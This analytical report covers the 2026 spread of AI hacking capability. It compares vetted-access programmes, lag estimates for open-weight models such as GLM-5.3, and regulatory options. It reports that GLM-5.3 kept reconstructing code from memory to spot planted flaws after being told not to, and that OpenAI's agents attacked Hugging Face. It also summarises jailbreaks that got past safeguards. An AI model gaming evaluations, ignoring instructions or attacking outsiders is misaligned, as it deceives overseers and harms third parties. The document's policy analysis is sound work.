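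There are too few people to check candidate vulnerabilities. By October Anthropic had found over 29,000 candidates and manually reviewed about 6,000. It has since launched a scanner that lets open-source maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves, and it has sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for all of its findings. This gets the reports out faster but moves the work of checking them from Anthropic to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

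Some of that work is wasted. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as low severity. Anthropic claims 94.2% of its findings are genuine, but Garrity questions how it counted duplicates and withdrawn reports.

Part of the difference may come from how many flaws the software has. If a scan raises ten false alarms in every project, 95% of its reports are correct in a neglected program where it finds 190 real flaws, but only 44% are correct in a carefully audited one where it finds eight. Since curl is among the most carefully audited programs, Stenberg's results are probably worse than most maintainers would see.

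The evidence for OpenAI's programme is also hard to interpret. OpenAI reports that ENISA used its models to find four flaws in software used by EU institutions, and that Poland's computer emergency team found six in a router system. The software's makers published fixes for all ten. ENISA also took part in a review of 27 software projects, in which maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 issues they assessed. But human experts worked alongside models from several AI developers in that review, so the results can't be attributed to OpenAI's models alone.

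OpenAI's biggest result came from its own search, in which researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to build working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software that runs many servers. Of those flaws, 588 were previously unknown. The search cost $1.2 million, TechCrunch reported, or about $1,300 per flaw. Accounts of the repairs differ. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) repeats a report that the owners had patched everything. International Business Times instead mentions 304 critical findings sent to maintainers with proposed patches, which protect users only after the maintainers accept them and the users install them.

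A developer can apparently find a great many flaws without giving the model to anyone. This somewhat supports Anthropic's case, because a small number of searchers can cover widely used software, but it doesn't help a company whose weak point is its own private code or a badly configured server.

The low number of fixes weakens Anthropic's argument more than it supports OpenAI's. A head start helps little if maintainers can't use it, and Anthropic wrote in June that the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and patching flaws. But if OpenAI had given a similar model to thousands of people looking for flaws, the same maintainers would have received even more reports. Wide access helps with the backlog only where the new users can repair their own software.

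### How long did the head start last?

The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* judged GPT-5.5-Cyber roughly equal to Anthropic's Mythos in attack tests. OpenAI introduced it on 7 May, 30 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI meant GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, not to be significantly more capable. Most of its ability was therefore already in GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had sold to the public, with safeguards, since late April. OpenAI's *Daybreak securing the world* describes a June update that also made GPT-5.5-Cyber better at finding and patching flaws.

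One rival's success shows that Anthropic couldn't contain the capability by limiting Mythos Preview to a small group, since it could control only its own share of the risk. That success doesn't refute Anthropic's forecast, which was about many companies.

Defenders' head start over criminals lasted longer, because a rival developer's model with working safeguards is much less useful to criminals than one they can download. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 5 November. If that model is roughly comparable to Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws, defenders had up to seven months to prepare. That is quite a long time, but maintainers were able to fix no more than a few hundred of the reported flaws.

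### Defenders who were turned away

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist and writer, and Joshua Saxe, the former Meta security lead, object that restriction falls hardest on ordinary defenders, the people it is supposed to protect. Criminals can use stolen accounts or open-weight models without asking permission, while a small company that follows the rules gets the public model with all its refusals.

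During the July attack by OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face's staff asked American models for help responding. The models refused, so the staff turned to a Chinese open-weight model. Defenders have to study an intruder's commands and code after a break-in, and a filter can mistake that work for planning an attack.

Giving access to a small circle of software makers would not have solved this problem. Glasswing is designed to fix flaws before anyone exploits them, but Hugging Face needed help after the intruder had got in. Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI launched the following month, is meant to cover incident response. However, a company under attack needs an answer within minutes, so it would have to apply before the attack, which many small firms won't think to do.

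The case is good evidence that safeguards can fail honest defenders in an emergency, but weaker evidence that everyone should have an unrestricted model. A developer could have quickly checked the identity of a company as well known as Hugging Face, so an emergency line for verified victims might have been enough. But the open-weight model was available without any such arrangement, and nobody had foreseen the need for one.

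Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many other defenders were also meeting high refusal rates across frontier models. According to The Vanguard USA, some researchers complained in November that the limits on Daybreak Blue left them at a disadvantage against attackers using open-weight models with the guardrails removed. The 2.0% completion rate suggests that their complaint has some merit, at least for advanced work.

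The developers accept much of this. OpenAI says it built GPT-5.6-Cyber partly because the earlier model kept refusing researchers' requests, and it is subsidising access for organisations with little money. Anthropic replies that ordinary defenders already have Claude Security, a product that uses its public models to scan code and suggest patches, and that it is expanding access to the stronger models as quickly as it safely can. These answers are reasonable for a company with time to plan, but they would have been little help to Hugging Face in July.

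### What is known about misuse

None of the best-known attacks came from vetted customers, though one might expect some by now if broad access were very dangerous. The hackers who struck organisations in 14 countries used a DeepSeek model, which requires no vetting. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's own, and OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved.

Giving a model to only a few organisations doesn't guarantee that outsiders can't use it, either. The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos* mentions an investigation into reported unauthorised access to Mythos Preview. The article is a weak source, and an investigation doesn't prove that an outsider got in. But if the report is right, someone may have bypassed the vetting while only a few dozen organisations had the model.

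Vetting users also doesn't limit a model to defence. If the reports about the NSA are correct, one approved user of Mythos has used it for offensive operations, though Anthropic may regard that use as legitimate.

The absence of known attacks by Daybreak members is mildly reassuring, but outsiders cannot see the companies' logs, and the companies mostly decide what to disclose. A careful criminal with a vetted account would also try to look like a penetration tester. OpenAI acknowledged in November that it was seeing more attempts to use its models to cause harm, but it did not publish enough to show how many succeeded.

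### Have the two systems converged?

In April the two companies' policies looked quite different. Both restricted access to their models' hacking skill, but Anthropic thought it had to do so by withholding an entire model from the public. About two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public and gave verified defenders a less restricted version. The two models were close in hacking skill, so this difference counts against the idea that similar capabilities force developers into the same decision.

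Anthropic's and OpenAI's approaches to access have since become more similar. Anthropic quadrupled the size of Glasswing and began selling Fable to the public. OpenAI became more careful with its most capable models, releasing GPT-6 Cyber first to a select group after rating it Critical. Each company now sells a guarded model to everyone and keeps a stronger or less restricted one for vetted users, and Google has a similar arrangement. NATO and ENISA use OpenAI's models and are reportedly also Glasswing partners, so the companies are to some extent vetting the same customers.

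This is decent evidence of correlated behaviour among developers that have a strong closed model to sell. Someone who knew only Anthropic's policy in June could have guessed the general form of Google's November policy. The most likely cause is the shared pressure that already existed in April.

The guess would have been much less accurate about scale. Glasswing had about 200 organisations after its June expansion, while OpenAI reported 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces for Daybreak in September. The totals aren't fully comparable, because many Daybreak members may have only Blue, which gives them far less than Mythos does. But OpenAI also accepts individuals, and an independent researcher looking for a capable model would care more about being eligible than about the similar structure.

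Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai haven't joined this convergence, because they publish their models' weights and so can't reserve the models' full capabilities for vetted users. Even the two leading American companies were diverging by the end of November. OpenAI was due to extend GPT-6 Cyber to the rest of its Red customers, while Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models.

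## How the capability spreads from one developer to the others

Anthropic and OpenAI can restrict access only to their own models. If another developer builds a model that is equally good at hacking and publishes its weights, anyone Anthropic and OpenAI turned away can use that model instead. Diffusion is the spread of a capability from the first developer that has it to other developers and users. A developer can develop the capability independently, train on a rival's outputs, learn a rival's methods from papers or new staff, steal a rival's weights, or download weights that a rival has published.

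### Working it out independently

Independent development probably explains most of the spread among the leading American companies. GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview within weeks, far too soon for OpenAI to have copied it. It is less obvious how companies with much less computing power could follow within months.

One explanation that circulated after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview is that the bottleneck is training environments, not computing power. A training environment is a practice setup, such as a vulnerable program on a sealed-off computer, with software that checks whether the model broke in. The argument rests on the observation that bigger pretraining runs tend to improve every skill a little, while a sharp jump in one skill usually comes from reinforcement learning aimed at it.

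A developer that already trains coding agents mainly still needs a large stock of hacking environments and enough worked examples for the model to succeed occasionally. Without some successes, reinforcement learning has nothing to reward. Building the environments and examples takes skilled work but not much hardware. On this view, existing open-weight models could probably reach Mythos Preview's level within about a year. The most useful thing rivals could learn from Anthropic was that the training works, which they should already have expected.

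The argument assumes that Anthropic trained Mythos Preview on security tasks, though the company says it did not do so explicitly. But the forecast has held up well. Z.ai writes on the model page for *GLM-5.3* that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and that every gain came from post-training (the stages after pretraining). Its scores on exploit benchmarks more than doubled. Iozzo's *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* found that the earlier GLM-5.1 matched Anthropic's Opus at finding bugs, although it shared a base model with GLM-5, and concluded that post-training matters more than architecture.

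Computing power does matter, though. Z.ai says the hacking skill grew as it scaled up post-training, and scaling takes hardware. Saxe explained on ChinaTalk that training a model on tasks lasting many hours means running thousands of copies in parallel for weeks or sometimes months. Carrying an attack through a network is that kind of task. The need for hardware may therefore be a small obstacle to building a model that can write an exploit but a much larger one to building a model that can complete a whole attack.

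### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the same abilities. The distiller sends the stronger model many questions and trains the weaker model on the answers. This is cheap because the distiller doesn't have to develop those abilities from scratch.

In April the White House accused China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to extract abilities from American models. According to Anthropic figures reported by The Next Web, three Chinese companies together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax ran more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek more than 150,000. By early April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about such campaigns through the Frontier Model Forum.

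These figures don't show how much hacking skill was transferred. DeepSeek's questions were mostly about basic logic and alignment. MiniMax asked by far the most questions, but none of the tests of attack skill described here included it. Z.ai, which built the summer's strongest open-weight model for cyberattacks, is not among the three companies.

Z.ai faces a separate accusation from researchers at Graphistry, which tested GLM-5.2 on security work. They suggested that the model may be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8", according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, and the claim remains unproven. GPT-5.5 had been public for less than two months when Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which is enough time to collect its answers for a last round of training but hardly enough to build the whole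 model around them.

Copying also does not easily explain how a model could outperform the one it learned from. At least one tester has reported that GLM-5.1 outperformed Opus 4.6 at exploiting undisclosed flaws. Distillation may have helped Z.ai get started, but the company must have made improvements of its own.

A developer's safeguards probably make it harder to distill hacking skill from its model. In June, when someone asked Fable 5 a risky security question, an older model answered, so anyone trying to distill Fable 5's hacking skill would have gained little by asking. But the safeguards don't stop anyone from distilling ordinary programming skill, and some hacking skill comes with it.

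### Methods and people

If environments are the bottleneck, published security tests may help other developers more than published papers do. A set of hacking tasks with automatic checking is also a training environment, so a developer could train a model on it as easily as test one. Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, for example, is public. Nobody has shown that a particular company trains on such tests.

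The evidence that people spread the capability when they change jobs is mostly anecdotal. Saxe, who founded the team at Meta that tests frontier models for hacking skill, says the people who do this work at different companies all more or less know one another. He has since left to co-found a security company. An engineer who changes jobs can't legally take the old employer's code, but will remember which experiments failed. Movement between employers should matter most among the American companies. It explains much less about GLM-5.3, because Chinese developers hire mostly in China.

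### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets its capabilities without having to train a model. No theft had been publicly confirmed by December 2025, so there is no basis for estimating how much theft has contributed to the spread. Copying a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro (5.6 terabytes) over a one-gigabit connection would take about twelve and a half hours, which gives a company some chance to notice.

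Theft would also spread the capability less widely than publication. A government that stole a model would probably keep it secret, since releasing it would reveal the theft and give everyone else the same capability. One more attacker, perhaps a very capable one, would have the model, but teenagers and small criminal groups would not.

Guarding only the model weights may not stop the capability from spreading, because a developer's training environments and notes on what worked could be nearly as useful to a rival that has its own base model.

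### When the skill gets out

Publishing the weights gives the skill to everybody at once. Let *a_i* be the month in which developer *i* reaches some level of hacking skill, and *d_i* the number of months it then waits before publishing its weights. The skill becomes available without safeguards at

T = min(*a_i* + *d_i*)

which is the smallest of the developers' totals.

| Developer | Reaches the skill (*a*) | Waits (*d*) | Publishes (*a* + *d*) |
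|---|---|---|---|
| A | Month 0 | Forever | Never |
| B | Month 2 | 12 months | Month 14 |
| C | Month 6 | 0 months | Month 6 |

Here T is 6. It would still be 6 if A vetted its customers more strictly or built its model a year later, or if B waited ten years. If C waited three months, T would be 9. C can delay T by at most eight months, because B publishes at month 14.

Only the developer with the smallest total matters, for the same reason that a release by any one of six developers is more likely than a release by a particular one. Because developers differ in speed and policy, a forecaster can't rely on just any developer's plans and needs to know which developer is likely to be C.

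A's caution does matter if C learns from A's model. Suppose C would reach the skill at month 10 on its own, but can reach it six months after getting access to a model worth distilling. In the example, C had the skill at month 6 because A sold access to the public from month 0. The next table varies when A and B start selling access to their models, which is a separate decision from publishing weights. C still publishes its weights as soon as it has the skill.

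| A sells public access from | B sells public access from | T |
|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | Month 2 | 6 |
| Month 3 | Never | 9 |
| Never | Never | 10 |
| Never | Month 2 | 8 |

If A keeps its model from the public, it delays C by four months when B does the same, but by only two when B sells to anyone who pays. The last row of the table resembles what happened in April, when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview but OpenAI sold GPT-5.5. OpenAI's safeguards would have made GPT-5.5 harder to learn from than an unguarded model, so the real delay may have been longer than the table suggests.

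The rule also works on real dates. If Mythos Preview sets the level and GLM-5.3 reached it, Z.ai was in C's position. On 14 August, a little over four months after Anthropic's announcement, Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That delay lengthened T by exactly two weeks, to just under five months. If Z.ai had never published, T would have been at most ten weeks longer, since Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 5 November. On this reckoning, defenders had less than five months to prepare, not the seven that Moonshot's date suggests.

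Unguarded access can also come from a closed model whose safeguards fail. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which bypass a model's refusals on almost any subject, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A closed developer can fix a jailbreak once it learns of it, but until it does, its wait, *d*, has effectively ended early. Theft of the model would also end the wait.

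### How far behind the open-weight models are

The lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in any model and its first appearance in an open-weight one. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at 4 to 7 months. AISI matched two open-weight models with closed models that scored about the same, then counted the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it. On a cyber range called The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released almost seven months before it.

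AISI gives less weight to the ranges because it has fewer of them. Its internal tests showed a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards institute NIST, combines many tasks into a single score. On its scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise an even chance of success to about 91%. In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was released in February, but only as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. GLM-5.2 was therefore about four months behind on hacking and six months behind overall, so the dangerous skill had spread faster than general ability.

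Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human expert. It used 291 tasks, and ten professionals calibrated the time estimates. In *Import AI 452*, Clark quotes its finding that Z.ai's GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the closed models. Lyptus also found that the length of task models could handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. GLM-5's lag happens to equal one doubling period, so it could handle tasks roughly half as long as the closed models' trend would predict.

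NIST estimated a lag of around four months for GLM-5.3, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's cyber index and estimated a longer lag for the same model.

| Measured by | Date | Open-weight model | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
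| Lyptus Research | Early 2026 | GLM-5 | Length of task | 5.7 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Closest closed model on short tasks and ranges | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Combined score | About 4 months |
| NIST | September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber assessment by CAISI | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | After GLM-5.3's release | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6–7 months |

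### What GLM-5.3 can do

Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios from CyScenarioBench. The model refused none and completed three at least once, which was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 eight months earlier. In a separate assessment, not identical to this one, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios.

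GLM-5.3's score of 3 out of 13 scenarios (23%) can't be compared with Mythos Preview's 29.2% on the same benchmark, because GLM-5.3's score counts every scenario it finished at least once, while Mythos Preview's is the share of all its runs that succeeded.

Anthropic published its own test results in September. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%) (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). If the models were equally good and the attempts independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide more than half the time. GLM-5.3 also took full control of the program in four of 100 tasks from a private Anthropic benchmark, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did so in none.

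The low cost is perhaps the more worrying result. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, turned two known flaws into a working attack on Chrome for $20.40, with eight hours of computer time and 20 minutes of a person's attention.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report getting past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against guarded Claude models. They conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do, though they accept that it also helps defenders.

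The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting such models. That justifies some suspicion, but Anthropic gains little commercially from announcing that a free model nearly equals one it had kept for selected partners. Outside evidence also supports the researchers' findings. Anthropic's testers used GLM-5.3 to build a browser exploit that could read files from a visitor's computer, and *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a similar exploit that Epoch AI built for Firefox with the same model.

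### Why the measurements disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from testing different skills. Z.ai's own figures, reported by KrASIA, show GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8% on the CyberGym benchmark) and far behind it at exploiting them (54.4% against 78.0% on ExploitBench). By CyberGym alone, the lag would be about two months, the time between the two models' releases. But leading models had saturated such tests by June, so a tie on CyberGym is weak evidence of which model is better.

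Results also depend on how a test is scored. Z.ai measured GLM-5.3 at 54.4% on ExploitBench, and Anthropic measured it at 12%. Both figures may be right, because the benchmark gives points for partial control of a target, whereas Anthropic's 12% counts only complete exploits. In a joint British and American test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) scored Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 32%, although it never reached the most serious kind of control on any of the 41 flaws. The best closed models reached it on 20 of them on average, so the 32% alone badly understates the gap.

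A jump at the frontier can also turn a small difference in measured capability into a large difference in estimated lag. The best closed models improved abruptly in April. If a tester judges GLM-5.3 equal to Mythos Preview, the estimated lag is four months, but if the tester judges it slightly weaker, the closest match is a model from February and the lag becomes six months. This may explain most of the disagreement between NIST and Epoch AI. Testers who compare a model with a smoothed trend rather than actual models would get a different estimate again.

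Test results also depend on how much effort the tester puts into the setup. AISI did not tune its setup to the open-weight models and thinks its results slightly underestimate them. Iozzo found that a good harness, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work, closes most of the gap with Opus. An attacker who cares about one target will spend more time on the harness than an institute testing a dozen models.

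Memory, by contrast, can inflate the scores. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs it reviewed, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which can make a planted change easy to spot. When Irregular forbade this in another test, the model repeatedly did it anyway. Closed models do this too, so it may not change the lag much, but both kinds of model may be worse at finding flaws in private code than their scores suggest.

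Four months is the safer assumption for a defender deciding how long there is to prepare, because a company loses much less by preparing too early than by preparing too late. The measurements that give longer lags are no worse than the one that gives four months.

### Has the spread done any harm?

Attackers have begun to use open-weight models. The clearest public case is still CrowdStrike's report of hackers using a DeepSeek model in 14 countries. Price may explain the choice. AISI put the cost of a full attempt on one of its cyber ranges at about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

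For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make 71 with V4-Pro. If each of those attempts had a 2% chance of success, and the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed about 76% of the time. A patient attacker who doesn't mind setting off alarms may therefore prefer the weaker model. Measuring the lag between models by ability alone leaves out this effect of price.

Criminals don't depend on open weights, however. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both closed models. He was not especially skilled. He claimed to be doing authorised security work, and the two models together flagged ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions.

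Uren concludes that guardrails can't separate criminals from honest testers without information about the user's intent, and that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desk. His example supports the first point better than the second. A closed developer that learned of this man could cut off his access and search its records for others like him, but a developer could do neither if he had downloaded the model's weights.

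In early autumn, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April. He thought there would have been more attacks, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden change. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little had visibly gone wrong.

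A wave of disclosures of critical flaws followed, which people called "Black October". One of the flaws was in GitLab, a platform where companies store and develop their software. The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to break-ins were strained. At the end of the month Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He now expected an expensive and turbulent period of repairs, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for it.

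The disclosures are weak evidence about open weights. A disclosure is a report of a flaw, often from someone trying to get it fixed, and a count of them doesn't show which model the finder used or whether a flaw was exploited before it was reported. Lambert thinks the most likely cause of the disclosures is that more people and money have gone into patching. In the last days of October, hackers were suspected of stealing billions from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, but he gives this little weight because such exchanges were losing large sums long before AI.

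The quiet month after GLM-5.3's release was weak evidence too. Criminals need time to build a new tool into their work, and victims may not discover a break-in for weeks. Saxe points out that nobody can directly observe how ransomware gangs use AI.

### Do patching and slow attackers matter more?

Saxe thinks the attention to models' abilities is misplaced. In his view, attackers still mostly trick people or use flaws that are already public, while defenders have used AI to fix tens of thousands of flaws. He also doubts that hacking alone can do lasting physical damage. When a Russian cyberattack cut off power to a couple of hundred thousand Ukrainians, the operators switched to manual control and restored it in about four hours.

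Attackers prefer known flaws, which remain dangerous even after a patch is released. The patch shows anyone who studies it where the flaw was, and every computer that hasn't installed it is still exposed. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview, working by itself, turned 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches and 8 of 21 patches to the core of Windows into working exploits. The attacker still has to find targets, deliver the attack and avoid detection. But writing the exploit used to require the scarcest expertise, and that obstacle has largely gone for public flaws.

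A little arithmetic makes the dispute easier to judge. Suppose a model becomes available at month T, attackers start using it *u* months later, and an organisation fixes a flaw at month P. The organisation is exposed for P − (T + *u*) months, or not at all if that number is negative. If T is 6, *u* is 3 and P is 20, it is exposed for 11 months. If C delays publishing by two months, the exposure falls to nine months. Without that delay, patching at month 10 would reduce it to one month.

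A month of delay helps defenders as much as patching a month sooner, so Saxe's side of the argument depends on which is easier to achieve. Patching has far more room to improve. At the rate maintainers have been fixing Glasswing's findings, another two or three months of delay would not help much. Relying on attackers to stay slow is also risky, because they can speed up without warning, and the hackers CrowdStrike tracks already have.

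Still, every organisation has to patch its own systems, and the ones with the least money and staff will do it last. A delay by the developer that sets T protects every organisation at once.

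## Rules for developers that differ

To give defenders more time, a government could make developers wait before they publish the weights of a model that hacks well. The wait would help only if the rule covered the developer that would otherwise publish first. If GLM-5.3 counts as equal to Mythos Preview, that developer in 2026 was Z.ai, based in Beijing.

Lawmakers have five broad designs to choose from, and each depends on a different assumption about developers.

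| Design | What it assumes | Does it reach the developer that publishes first? |
|---|---|---|
| One minimum standard for all | Developers are alike enough for one set of duties | Only if the government has power over that developer |
| Duties triggered by measured capability | Equally capable models are equally dangerous, whoever makes them | Yes, if someone tests the model before publication |
| Duties scaled to size or record | Large or careless developers cause most of the risk | Often not, since it may be small or new |
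| Duties on hosts and distributors | Most users go through a few companies | No, but it reaches many of the model's users |
| Preparing defenders | Some developer will publish whatever the rules say | It doesn't need to |

### One minimum standard for all

A minimum standard is easy to write if it requires something every developer can do, such as publishing a safety framework. But this requirement wouldn't delay the release of a model's weights, because Z.ai could publish both on the same day.

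A stricter standard might require every developer to screen requests and close abusive accounts. No developer can do that for downloaded copies, so the rule would effectively ban open-weight developers from publishing their model weights.

There may be good reasons for such a ban above some level of hacking skill. But a legislature should decide on it openly, after hearing from the companies that rely on downloadable models, rather than impose it by accident through a rule written for closed models.

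### Lines drawn by size and computing power

Most AI laws put their main duties only on developers or models above some threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, describes four kinds of threshold, based on the developer's size, the cost of training the model, the model's test results, or its impact, such as how many people use it.

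They advise against using a developer's size to decide which companies to regulate. DeepSeek showed that a small company can build an influential and possibly risky model, and even OpenAI and Anthropic have few employees by the standards of big business. A size threshold might miss such companies and cover a huge retailer that is only trying AI out.

Laws most often base their threshold on the computing power used in training, measured in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, so it knows early whether the law will apply. But better algorithms and distillation can both produce more skill from the same computing power. The total also doesn't indicate how the developer will release the model. Bommasani and colleagues would use it only as an easy first filter.

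Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts by default as posing systemic risk. The European Commission can add others, for instance because of their test results or because they have 10,000 registered business users. Any developer that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

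California's law on frontier models, SB 53 of September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law. Illinois legislators considered a related proposal in 2025 that would require yearly outside audits.

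ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese models used about 2 × 10^25 operations. That is above the European threshold of 10^25 but well below the Californian threshold of 10^26.

| Measure | Where the line is | Are the largest Chinese models above it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations, or the Commission's decision | Yes |
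| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | No, as of October 2026 |
| US order of 2 June | A classified test of hacking skill | Unknown, and taking part is voluntary |
| China's draft export rules | 10^26 operations, 2 trillion parameters, or a world top-ten ranking | Yes, by parameters or ranking |

California's law therefore covers the companies that tend to reach a skill first, but not those most likely to publish the weights of models that have it. The law is still useful, because an incident at OpenAI can hurt people whether or not anyone publishes weights. However, it can't do much about when everyone gets the skill.

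European law covers the right developers but is hard to enforce. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order the company to withdraw or recall a model, but a recall can't remove copies that have already been downloaded.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that companies can use to show they comply. When the Commission listed the signatories in August 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had signed all of it, and xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta had refused, and none of the five Chinese developers was on the list. Meta's refusal mattered less than it seemed to, because companies have the same legal duties whether or not they sign.

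None of these laws takes much account of a developer's record. A legislature could require extra inspections at a company whose agents have attacked outsiders. This would make sense because containment depends on how carefully a company works. But a new developer has no record, and most of what outsiders know about the others comes from what those companies disclose. OpenAI's record may look worse than Z.ai's partly because OpenAI publishes more about its failures.

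### Lines drawn by what a model can do

Bommasani and colleagues think that duties meant to prevent misuse should depend on how a model performs in tests of the relevant skill. The American order of 2 June 2026 takes this approach, directing several agencies to design a classified test of hacking skill within 60 days. According to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

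A participating developer gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The developer and the government can then choose those partners together, though Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that the order gives no criteria for this.

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, since a developer could train on them, but it is less clear why the procedure has to be secret too.

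In June, R&D World (2026) placed cheap open-weight models below the order's threshold "for now". GLM-5.3 then came close to Mythos Preview, the model that had prompted the order, at building exploits. If the threshold is near Mythos Preview's level, an open-weight model has probably reached it or soon will. But the American review is voluntary, so it is of little use when a Chinese company has no reason to take part.

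A more general difficulty with this design is timing, because nobody can score a model until it exists. A regulator needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed model, and although anyone can test an open-weight model, they can usually do so only after its release.

A law also has to use either a fixed score or a ranking to decide which models it covers. A fixed score brings more developers under the law each year as their models improve, including developers far behind the leaders. A ranking such as China's top ten keeps the number of covered models small, but a model can drop out of the top ten without becoming less dangerous. A fixed score is therefore much better for a rule about hacking.

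### China's draft export rules

China's government has more power than any other over the companies most likely to publish first. Its draft export controls of 16 October list 23 AI technologies. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin, sets out which ones companies could not export at all and which would need a licence.

The draft would ban the export of AI technology that generates malicious code and adapts it to avoid detection. The ban would apply if the technology meets certain technical thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The draft would also require a licence for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery and for the weights and other core technology of any model above one of the three lines in the table.

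Exemptions would weaken this measure, which at first looks like the one best suited to delaying the spread. Technology already in the public domain through open-source release would be free of controls. A company that wants to open-source a restricted technology could get an automatic licence. According to the commerce ministry's explanation in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), such exports could leave more or less as soon as the exporter reports them. Moonshot might therefore need a licence to publish a model as big as Kimi K3, but it would probably get one easily.

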